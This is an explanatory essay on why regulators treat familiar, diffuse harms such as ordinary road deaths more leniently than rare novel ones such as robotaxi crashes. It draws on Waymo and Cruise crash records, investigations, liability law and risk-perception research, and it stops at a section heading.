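# Why routine harms and rare new harms are regulated unequally, from road deaths to AI

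## Ordinary road deaths and deaths caused by machines

Governments regulate cars, aircraft, medicines and factories, and have recently begun to regulate artificial intelligence. The strictness of these rules depends only loosely on how many accidental deaths each source causes. Officials may change little in response to a familiar hazard that kills tens of thousands of people a year, while a single injury from a new one can prompt a federal investigation. This matters for AI because most AI systems are new, so regulators tend to treat their accidents more strictly.

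Driverless cars are the best case for studying this unequal regulation because they do the same job as human drivers, on the same streets, and both leave crash records. A driverless car drives itself with no human ready to take over, and a robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Systems such as Ford's BlueCruise, which need an alert person behind the wheel, do not make a car driverless.

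### The two records

An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or about 100 a day, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. The figure includes anyone, inside or outside a vehicle, who dies within 30 days of a crash on a public road. It is 6.7% below the 2024 figure and well below the 43,230 deaths of 2021, but above the 32,744 of 2014. Worldwide, crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026), and they remain the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29.

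Most of the driverless record comes from one company, Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes causing any reported injury. That is about 3 serious crashes instead of 58, and roughly 180 injury crashes instead of more than 1,000.

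Any comparison between 36,640 deaths and Waymo's handful of serious crashes has to account for the miles driven. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, and at that pace the country's traffic covers Waymo's entire driverless mileage in some 43 minutes. Human driving does more harm in total at present because it covers so many more miles. To judge what would happen if one kind of driving replaced the other, the better measure is the number of deaths per mile, which shows how dangerous each mile is. For all American traffic in 2025, the rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

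The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Waymo (2026) put its total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, so the fleet had added around 50 million in a single quarter. A fleet growing that fast will have more crashes each year even if every mile gets safer, and people who follow the news will hear about the crashes but not the mileage. Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for other companies because, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had 41 driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that was many or few for the distance its cars drove.

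### The human benchmark

A driverless crash rate means little without a benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. No ready-made figure exists, because crash rates vary widely between cities. Waymo estimates that people have almost four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Reporting differs even more, so a raw comparison would make driverless cars look far worse than they are. Until June 2025, a company with driverless cars had to tell NHTSA about almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Human drivers do not report roughly half of all their crashes and a third of those that injure someone.

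Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with the problem by reading the reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Their study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They removed duplicates and incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control, or without an actual crash, which left 736. For each one, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a well-known company name. Only 159 met that test, including 79 doubtful cases that the researchers kept to avoid making the automated cars look safer than they were. Sixty-four of the crashes involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles of such driving.

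This works out to 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

Waymo and the IIHS researchers built their benchmarks differently. Waymo weights the human data towards the districts where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. The IIHS team, Teoh and colleagues, used whole urban areas and counted only crashes that police recorded. Waymo therefore puts human drivers at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS team puts them at 1.49. Their figures for Waymo's own rate also differ, at 0.67 and 0.28 respectively, because the IIHS team left out minor incidents. Yet the two analyses find similar reductions, of 82% and 81%. They cover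 different periods, so some of that closeness is luck, but such similar results from such different methods are hard to attribute to a convenient choice of benchmark. Both analyses rely on Waymo for the number of miles its cars drove.

Some of Waymo's advantage has little to do with driving skill. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, since airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo reports 82% fewer airbag crashes. The age of the cars doesn't explain much either. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study insurance claims over 25 million miles, and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than for recent models alone. It matters more that neither benchmark includes freeways and that none of the cities gets much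 snow.

The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it measures how people actually drive rather than how well a sober, attentive person could. Teoh and colleagues add that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". The benchmark is still the right standard for comparing two sources of harm, because driverless cars would replace drunk and distracted drivers too. A fair objection is that a robotaxi mostly replaces a hired driver, who may be better or worse than average, but no public data give a crash rate for taxis and ride-hailing cars across the same range of crashes.

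Driverless cars have not yet driven enough to show whether they have more or fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. The IIHS team found no fatal crash in the 50 million miles it studied. Human drivers in the same places would be expected to have about one over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about one time in three. Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category because it has not driven enough miles to compare them separately.

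### Being in a crash and causing one

All these rates count every crash a car was in, whoever caused it. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). A count of deaths in crashes involving driverless cars would include him, although another car hit him first.

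Most of Waymo's crashes do not appear to be the Waymo car's fault. Teoh and colleagues judged it to be the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in 5 more. The Waymo was standing still before 28 of the 64 crashes. In rear-end crashes between two vehicles, other drivers ran into a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead twice.

Counting by involvement is fair because the human benchmark also includes blameless drivers, but it probably understates the difference in harm caused. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If each crash has one main contributor, human drivers cause a little over 2 police-reported crashes per million miles, while Waymo's cars caused at most 0.2. This rough estimate relies on accounts that the companies wrote themselves, but it suggests that the usual headline phrase, "a crash involving a Waymo", is a poor guide to the car's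 role in the crash.

### Two kinds of harm

Ordinary car crashes are the standard example of *diffuse routine harm*, which is familiar harm spread over many separate events and many responsible people. The road deaths of 2025 came from tens of thousands of crashes, each with its own drivers, and no organisation is responsible for the total. *Concentrated novel harm* comes from a new source and focuses attention and responsibility on one event and one organisation, even if it hurts only one person. For instance, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

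Officials mostly encounter diffuse harm as statistical lives, meaning deaths expected or prevented in a population without anyone knowing whose they are. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates that 16,750 people died on American roads in the first half of 2026, 425 fewer than in the same months of 2025. If the estimate is right, several hundred people are alive who would have died at the earlier rate. None of them knows it, and no journalist could find one to interview. Nor can anyone identify the people who escaped the 55 serious crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided. The man in Dallas, by contrast, was an identifiable person with a family.

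The convenient contrast between diffuse routine harm and concentrated novel harm combines four differences: how many people die in each event, how familiar the source is, how many parties are responsible, and whether a person or a machine was in control. An ordinary fatal crash and a robotaxi death differ in the last three. Other accidents combine these features differently.

| Accident | Deaths per event | Familiarity | Who is responsible | In control |
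|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car crash | Usually one | Everyday | A different driver each time | Person |
| Bus crash | Can be dozens | Everyday vehicle, rare disaster | One driver and one operator | Person |
| Airliner crash | Can be hundreds | Old technology, rare disaster | An airline, a manufacturer, sometimes air traffic control | Pilots and automation together |
| Defective airbag | Usually one | Everyday product, hidden fault | One manufacturer, across all the cars fitted with it | Person drives, device fails |
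| Robotaxi kills a pedestrian | One | New | One company, for its whole fleet | Machine |

Twenty people who die in one bus crash and twenty who die in separate car crashes have died in much the same way, in familiar vehicles with human drivers. If the bus crash gets a national inquiry and the car crashes do not, the reason cannot be novelty or distrust of machines. It might be the number of deaths in one place, or the presence of a single operator to question. Governments also investigate airliner crashes very thoroughly, though passenger flight is generations old, so a source of harm need not be new to get strict treatment.

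The airbag is the most useful comparison for a robotaxi. A faulty inflator kills people one at a time, in separate crashes often years apart, so the deaths are as spread out as ordinary road deaths. But one company made the part and every copy has the same fault, so regulators can hold that company responsible and recall the part. When a robotaxi kills one pedestrian, attention and responsibility are likewise concentrated, even though the deaths are not. If regulators treat robotaxis about as harshly as faulty airbags, having a single company to hold responsible may be enough to explain it. Any harsher reaction has to come from the newness of the technology or from the fact that a machine was driving.

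AI can also cause harm that is both new and diffuse, a combination that none of these accidents shows. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice is a new kind of machine run by one company, but the injuries may result from thousands of private conversations that nobody connects. A regulator who waits for a dramatic event could miss them.

How far is the unequal treatment of these harms reasonable, and what should people who make rules for AI do about it? One answer is to accept it, because new technologies run by single organisations may deserve stricter treatment than their death tolls alone would justify. Another is to correct it by regulating humans and machines alike according to how many lives each rule is expected to save. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, leaned this way when the IIHS study came out. He said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive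 that the technology should be judged on data from millions of miles, "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video". A third answer is to use the inequality. On this view, legislators will act for a short period after a vivid accident, and advocates of AI safety should have rules ready for it, including rules against harms that would never make the news.

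## How regulators respond to human drivers and to driverless fleets

### After an ordinary fatal crash

When a human driver kills someone on an American road, the local police usually handle the whole investigation. Officers examine the scene, test the driver if they suspect drink or drugs, and write a report. Prosecutors rarely bring a homicide charge unless the driver was drunk, drove recklessly or fled, because in most states a moment's inattention is not enough to support one. An insurer pays the family up to the policy limit, and the driver normally keeps their licence. The state sends the details to NHTSA, which adds the death to a national database.

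The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates a small number of these crashes each year, mostly those that killed many people or offer a wider lesson, and NHTSA investigates when it suspects a vehicle defect. But NHTSA does not investigate whether other motorists might repeat a driver's mistake, because it has no power over how they drive.

### Tempe and San Francisco

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed, but the operator was watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classed her as a pedestrian because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

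Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Uber had already stopped its tests in every city, and in May it closed the Arizona operation. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but they charged Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Regulators restricted Cruise before the crash that ended its service. On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing and limousine companies, voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. Lee (2023), in *Are self-driving cars already safer than human drivers?*, reports that Cruise cars had two serious crashes within hours of each other a week after the vote, and that the next day the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the company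 to halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

On the night of October 2, a woman walked into a San Francisco crosswalk against the signal. A Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so the car dragged her about 20 feet towards the kerb.

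More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next morning, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions about it. In the meetings with NHTSA and the DMV, a poor internet connection probably spoiled the playback, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. NHTSA received a copy of the video that day. But Cruise left the dragging out of its written report that afternoon and out of another report ten days after the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

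NHTSA opened an investigation on October 16. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and within days the company stopped driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars to correct the software. Cruise later paid three penalties: $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report, and $112,500 to the CPUC (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). The chief executive resigned, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

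### Waymo's incidents, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission district. A city supervisor, Jackie Fielder, responded by proposing that each county's voters decide whether driverless cars may operate there. Cities in California have no such power, and the state did not restrict Waymo's service over the cat's death.

That December, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets. The company suspended its service until it could clear them. The CPUC said it was looking into the stoppages, although no one had reported an injury. A human driver who freezes at a dark traffic light holds up one street, but Waymo's cars stopped in many places at once because they run the same software and rely on the same remote staff when unsure.

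In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, after one passed a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin then documented 19 more such passes, and Waymo issued a software recall in December. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for finishing installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Police ticket some human drivers for illegally passing school buses. State school-transport officials, who survey bus drivers, estimate that there are around 40 million illegal passes by human drivers in a school year.

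On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica. She had got out of a car and run into the road from between two waiting vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph before it braked. The limit there was 25 mph, though a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

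Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day. Five days later the agency opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The notice announcing it, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), records one incident and one injury. About 500 people died on American roads in those five days. The NTSB began its own inquiry, and the DMV and the California Highway Patrol met with Waymo to review the collision, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

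Waymo argues that the collision shows how well its cars drive. It says the car had slowed to under 6 mph at impact, while a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to its own model. Waymo modeled the human driver as starting at the same speed as the car. NHTSA is asking whether that speed was too high with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. Few police officers would ask that of a human driver going 8 mph under the limit.

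### Two pedestrians thrown into a robotaxi's path

In the Dallas death of August 2026, as in the Cruise case, a human driver first hit a pedestrian who had stepped into the street away from a crosswalk. *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault* (Templeton, 2026) gives the fullest account. Brad Templeton worked on Google's car project in its early years, so he is not neutral, and many of his details come from Waymo.

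| | San Francisco, October 2023 | Dallas, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First vehicle | A Nissan, whose driver fled | An SUV doing 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, whose driver stayed |
| Robotaxi | Ran the woman over, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet | Had slowed from 24 to 5 mph when the man struck its left rear side, then stopped |
| Result | Severe injuries | Death |
| Police on fault | Mostly the Nissan's driver; they also cited the pedestrian | Nobody |
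| Company's account | Left out the dragging | Gave speeds and distances within days |
| Consequences for the company | Suspension, recall and $2.1 million in penalties | No known suspension, recall or fine |

Regulators treated Cruise more harshly, although the woman in San Francisco survived and the man in Dallas died, so the severity of the injury cannot explain the difference. Responsibility for the first impact cannot explain it either, because the robotaxi was not responsible for that impact in either case.

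It is unclear how much of the difference came from Cruise withholding facts. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to examine what it had told regulators, blamed the suspension almost entirely on Cruise's dealings with officials and called it "a direct result of a proverbial self-inflicted wound". But the firm's assignment did not cover the safety of Cruise's cars, and its lawyers interviewed no regulators, so the investigation was likely to find the cause in poor communication.

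The official actions are better evidence, because each has a stated reason. All three financial penalties were for what Cruise said or failed to say. The recall was for the software, and Cruise would have had to issue one even if it had been fully candid, since any of its 950 cars might have dragged someone in the same way. NHTSA opened its investigation before the California DMV's suspension and about two weeks after receiving the full video. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) bases the suspension on both a rule against misrepresenting safety information and a separate finding that the vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation".

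A case in which the car clearly did something wrong and the company reported it is a better test of how much candour helps a company than Dallas, where Waymo had nothing comparable to hide. The school bus case nearly fits: Waymo's cars repeatedly broke a law that protects children, and the company recalled its software but kept running in Austin and Atlanta. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a Waymo stopped on a teenage passenger's foot in November 2025 and stayed there until rescuers lifted the car. That incident also appears in a federal crash report, and Waymo continued to operate in the area.

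These comparisons suggest that if Cruise had been open with regulators, it would still have faced an investigation and a recall, and perhaps another temporary fleet cut like August's, but would probably have avoided the indefinite suspension. The evidence is imperfect, because Waymo's school-bus violations happened in states with looser rules than California's, and Waymo had a stronger safety record. Cruise's closure is even harder to attribute to regulators. General Motors cited the cost of expanding and growing competition, and it had lost more than $8 billion on the company, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*.

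The fatal Dallas crash also involved both a human driver and a robotaxi. The SUV's driver was speeding and struck the man first, at seven times the Waymo's speed. The police did not publish that driver's name or find anyone at fault. Waymo published its car's speed and the distance at which it had detected the man. Templeton considered whether a computer might have predicted the first collision and driven clear, but nobody seems to have asked the same about the SUV's driver.

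### Licences, permits and crash reports

Much of this difference follows from how American law divides responsibility for driving. States license drivers, and the federal government regulates vehicles. When a person drives badly, the state can suspend that person's licence. In a driverless car the driver is part of the vehicle, so bad driving can count as a product defect, and NHTSA can order the manufacturer to recall every vehicle with that defect. An error that would get a motorist a ticket can therefore lead to federal action covering thousands of cars, even if no official involved cares whether a person or a computer was driving.

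In California, a company also needs permits from the DMV to run cars without drivers and from the CPUC to carry passengers in them. A person gets a driving licence by passing a short test, usually in their teens, and seldom has to take it again. The DMV can review a fleet's permit at any time and suspend it immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. When it did so in October 2023, all of Cruise's driverless cars in the state had to stop. Suspending the licence of the Nissan's driver would have taken only one driver off the road.

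Texas regulated driverless cars more lightly. A 2017 law stopped its cities from regulating them and required little of operators beyond insurance, registration and a data recorder. In 2025 the legislature passed a law requiring operators to get state authorisation, which officials can suspend. By the time of the Dallas crash, the state had the power to stop Waymo's service there if it found a reason to.

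Reporting rules determine which crashes the federal regulator hears about. Under an order first issued in 2021, NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Human drivers don't have to report crashes to NHTSA. They may have to tell the police or an insurer, but NHTSA gets the details mainly when someone dies. According to the Santa Monica notice, the company's own crash report prompted the investigation. If a parent driving home from the school had bumped the same child at the same speed, NHTSA would almost certainly never have known.

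The order also covers crashes in which the driverless car was not at fault. In July 2026, a driver making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into a stationary Waymo. Because the cyclist went to hospital, Waymo had to report the crash as one with serious injuries (The Machine Record, *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). The driver who caused the crash did not have to report it to NHTSA.

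Companies also have less right to stay silent. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case, but American courts do not extend that protection to corporations. A driver can decline to explain a crash to the police, while a robotaxi company has to file a written description. Filing an incomplete one can be a crime, as Cruise found.

### Negligence and product liability

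Private lawsuits widen the gap. A person who sues a human driver normally has to prove negligence, meaning that the driver took less care than a reasonable person would have and that this caused the injury. The court looks at what one driver did in one place. Even a clear win may bring in little money, because many drivers have few assets and carry only the insurance the law requires. In Texas, the minimum coverage is $30,000 for each injured person.

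Someone hurt by a driverless car can also bring a product liability claim. If the claim is for defective design, many courts ask whether the manufacturer could have adopted a reasonable alternative that would have made the product safer. The plaintiff does not have to show that the car drove worse than a person would have. This test could be damaging for a company like Cruise, which told NHTSA in its recall filing that new software would have kept the car still after it hit the woman. Cruise had written that software within a month, so a safer design was evidently possible.

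A design claim also involves examining the company's internal messages and test results, and a finding against one car suggests that the others may have the same defect. Cruise reportedly paid the woman around $10 million, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). The settlement was that large partly because of the dragging and the scandal over the company's reports, and partly because General Motors could pay it and the driver who caused the crash had disappeared.

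Product liability does not always favour the victim. Proving a design defect usually takes expensive expert witnesses, so a person with a minor injury may find it easier to sue a careless driver than a software company. Robotaxi companies have a strong incentive to settle such claims quickly.

### Old risks and new ones

The lawyer Peter Huber gave a more general explanation in *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* (1983), an article in the *Virginia Law Review*. He observed that American legislators had set up two systems for controlling hazards. Regulators screened new drugs, pesticides and nuclear plants before anyone could use them, and the applicant had to show that they were safe enough. Hazards already in use remained legal until an agency had gathered evidence for a standard and defended it, often in court.

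The burden of proof depends on when a hazard arrived. When the evidence is thin or regulators delay a decision, the old product stays in use while the new one waits. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, for example, left some 62,000 chemicals on the market and required manufacturers to notify the government before making a new one.

Huber thought the division arose for understandable reasons. Banning something people already use causes visible losses to workers, owners and customers, who will fight the ban. Refusing a new product disappoints the applicant, but the future customers who also lose out do not yet know what they would have gained. He objected that new technologies are often safer than those they replace, so strict screening can keep people exposed to the older and greater danger.

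Human driving is a long-established hazard. Americans had been driving for more than half a century before Congress passed the first general car safety law in 1966, and no agency has ever had to decide whether human drivers as a group are safe enough to allow. California's permits for driverless cars are a screening system of the kind Huber described. His account fits federal regulation less well, because neither old nor new car models need federal approval before sale. It also does little to explain why regulators reacted so differently to Cruise and Waymo, which were equally new.

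### Drivers vote

Huber's point about who will fight a ban applies especially well to cars. The United States has around 240 million licensed drivers, most of whom can vote, and a rule that restricts how they drive annoys them daily. In 1974, federal rules required that new cars not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the requirement, and Congress banned it that year, although seat belts were saving lives. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made new cars warn drivers who exceeded the speed limit by 10 mph.

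Officials risk losing fewer votes by suspending a driverless fleet than by restricting human drivers. A suspension inconveniences some passengers and a company from another city, but nobody has to give up their own car. Regulators can also get results faster with a fleet, since one company can change how all its cars drive with a software update, while campaigners against speeding have to persuade millions of people separately.

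People whose jobs depend on driving have a further reason to want strict rules, and an accident can help supporters argue for rules they wanted for other reasons. New York state senator Luis Sepulveda, who has proposed requiring a human driver in every vehicle for hire, told John Stossel in an interview for Reason that he wanted to protect more than 100,000 jobs. When Stossel raised the safety figures, Sepulveda answered that a Waymo had struck a child in California. In March 2026, branches of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) filed a complaint against Waymo with the CPUC. Much of it concerned children riding alone, and SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026) includes news reports about the school buses and Santa Monica as exhibits.

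Driverless fleets also have political advantages. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, is among the richest in the world and can pay for lobbyists and lawyers wherever it operates. Waymo's passengers are becoming a political constituency. By Stossel's count, its weekly rides rose from 50,000 to 500,000 in two years, and withdrawing the service gets harder as more people rely on it.

### The GM ignition switch

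If regulators are harsh on robotaxis because a machine is driving, they should be gentler when a company's faulty product kills people in ordinary cars. One test is the case of General Motors, which from the early 2000s sold small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving. When it slipped, the engine cut out, the steering and brakes lost power assistance, and the airbags did not inflate in a crash. A person was driving in every case, and the ignition switch was about as familiar as any technology in the car.

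Some GM engineers knew about the faulty ignition switch before the Cobalt went on sale. In 2006 one of them approved a stronger version without changing the part number, which made the fault much harder for outsiders to trace. GM did not begin recalling cars for the defect until February 2014, and it eventually recalled about 2.6 million. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

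Once the facts came out, Congress summoned GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, and she dismissed 15 employees. NHTSA imposed a $35 million penalty, the largest the law then allowed. In 2015 the company agreed to pay $900 million to settle federal criminal charges, which included concealing the defect from NHTSA. The compensation fund paid out almost $600 million more.

This result is evidence against the idea that officials are harsh mainly because they distrust automation. GM and Cruise had each sold or operated vehicles that shared a fault, and both had misled the same regulator. Both avoided trial through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company meets certain conditions. Federal penalties were $935 million for GM and $2 million for Cruise. NHTSA's current investigations of Tesla fit the same pattern. Government Technology reports that Tesla's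 cars have allegedly run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road while using the company's Full Self-Driving software. The agency is investigating the manufacturer even though a human is supposed to supervise the software.

Regulators acted much faster on Cruise than on GM. NHTSA staff considered investigating the airbag failures in GM's cars in 2007 and again in 2010, but decided against it both times. GM's recall came more than a decade after the first internal warnings, while Cruise lost its permits 22 days after one woman's injury. Part of the reason is practical. A Cobalt that crashed with its engine off looked like a car whose driver had made a mistake, and investigators had to find the pattern among thousands of other crashes. Cruise's car recorded the dragging on video, and the company had to report the crash at once.

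GM also kept selling cars throughout, because American carmakers don't need a permit that an official could suspend. Corporate fault can explain the size of GM's penalties and the penalties Cruise paid, but not why one minor injury in Santa Monica was enough to start an investigation before anyone had found a fault. The reporting rules partly explain that low threshold. The newness of the technology, and perhaps its lack of a human driver, may explain the rest.

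### Where regulators are lenient

Regulators treat driverless fleets strictly after an accident but let them onto the road fairly easily. Under the 1966 law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA acts afterwards if it finds a violation or a defect. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but include no driving test for software. Waymo could put driverless Jaguars on the road without federal approval because the cars still had a steering wheel and pedals and met the existing standards. By contrast, an American company that develops a new heart drug has to spend years proving that it is safe and effective before the first sale.

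Traffic law has also been lenient with driverless cars. California police could not write an ordinary ticket to a car with no driver, and they gained the power to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company instead only in July 2026. The law attaches no penalty to the notice, as *Waymo is Murder*, a fiercely hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, points out. A driver who ran into the back of a Waymo in Denver in August 2026 got a citation for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). For a small violation with no injury, a human driver can face a more definite punishment than Waymo.

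Investigations often end without new demands on the company. In May 2024, NHTSA began looking into 22 incidents in which Waymo cars had hit objects such as gates and parked vehicles or seemed to break traffic laws. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed the case 14 months later without further action, citing two recalls that Waymo had already made. A recall here usually means a software update, which costs Waymo far less than it costs a carmaker to replace a part in millions of vehicles. The NTSB has no enforcement powers, so it cannot order a recall and can only recommend changes.

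The investigations have not stopped Waymo from growing. The day after NHTSA opened the Santa Monica case, the company announced that it would start carrying passengers to and from San Francisco International Airport. It has since moved into more cities. Waymo did stop service across several states in the spring of 2026, after videos showed two of its cars halted in floodwater in Atlanta, but the company made that decision itself, according to the Dallas Observer.

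The inequality is much greater in what triggers an investigation than in what a company is allowed to do afterwards. One minor injury can lead two federal agencies to investigate, but of the two robotaxi companies that charged for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2023, only the one that misled its regulators lost its permits. Even without a penalty, an investigation may lead a company to slow its expansion or program its cars more cautiously to avoid another. Nobody has measured how many crashes that caution prevents, or how many additional crashes human drivers cause while the fleet grows more slowly.

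## Dread and the fear of unknown risks

Psychologists who study risk argue that people judge a hazard by its qualities as well as its death toll, and that some qualities make a hazard frightening even if it kills very few. This is a well-known explanation for why a minor injury like the one in Santa Monica can cause so much alarm. The evidence comes from a small number of surveys and fits nuclear power much better than robotaxis.

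### Starr's accident records

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on nuclear reactors, tried to infer how much risk Americans accept from the risks they already ran. He assumed that society had learned through long experience to strike a tolerable balance between each technology's benefits and the deaths it causes, so he could infer acceptable risk from accident statistics. Starr estimated the risk and the money value of several activities and plotted voluntary and involuntary activities on separate curves. From the gap between the curves, he concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as valuable could be eight times as dangerous.

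Writers on risk still quote Starr's figure of 1,000, but the evidence for it is very weak. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and found that risk rose with about the second power of benefit for voluntary activities and the sixth for involuntary ones. The refitted curves cross, so no single ratio separates them. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily, because he had not given it a benefit.

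Two of the other three points were commercial aviation and motor vehicles, so Starr counted driving as an involuntary risk, although it is now the usual example of a voluntary one. Both views have some merit, since people choose to drive, but in much of the United States they could not keep a job without a car.

Otway and Cohen also objected to the method because people act on the risks they perceive, while accident records show only the risks they actually ran. A high death toll on the roads might mean that drivers had weighed the danger against the benefits and accepted it, or it might mean that they underestimated the danger or had no other way to travel.

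### Thirty activities and nine qualities

The alternative was to ask people. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues gave 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, a list of 30 activities and technologies ranging from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants rated how much each benefited society, and others rated its risk of death. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and rated it on nine qualities, such as how new it was and whether it killed people one at a time or many at once.

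Half of the judgements were that the activity should be safer. This was a problem for Starr, because if people think many existing risks are too high, existing levels of risk cannot show what people accept.

The nine ratings overlapped a good deal. If participants considered a risk new, for example, they usually also thought science understood it poorly. Fischhoff's team used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds questions whose answers rise and fall together and replaces each group with a single score, called a factor. Similarly, a tailor who had measured the height, arm length, leg length, waist and chest of 30 customers could replace each customer's five numbers with one score for length and one for girth, and lose little information. Researchers have to name the groups themselves, and they sometimes disagree about the names.

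Two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the average ratings. The larger factor reflected how involuntary, uncontrollable, new, delayed and poorly understood a risk was. The smaller mainly reflected how likely a mishap was to kill, and to a lesser extent how many people it would kill at once and how much people dreaded the risk. Later surveys grouped these qualities somewhat differently and produced the two concepts researchers use today. *Dread risk* covers a perceived lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal outcomes and involuntary exposure. *Unknown risk* covers hazards that are new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood.

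Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, mapped 81 hazards by dread and unknown risk. Nuclear reactor accidents are very high on dread and above the middle on unknown risk. Car accidents are close to the middle on dread and near the bottom on unknown risk, because everyone knows how they happen. Commercial aviation is also low on unknown risk but well above cars on dread. Slovic reported that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, and that unknown risk mattered much less. Experts' judgements of risk followed the expected number of deaths more closely.

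### The survey repeated

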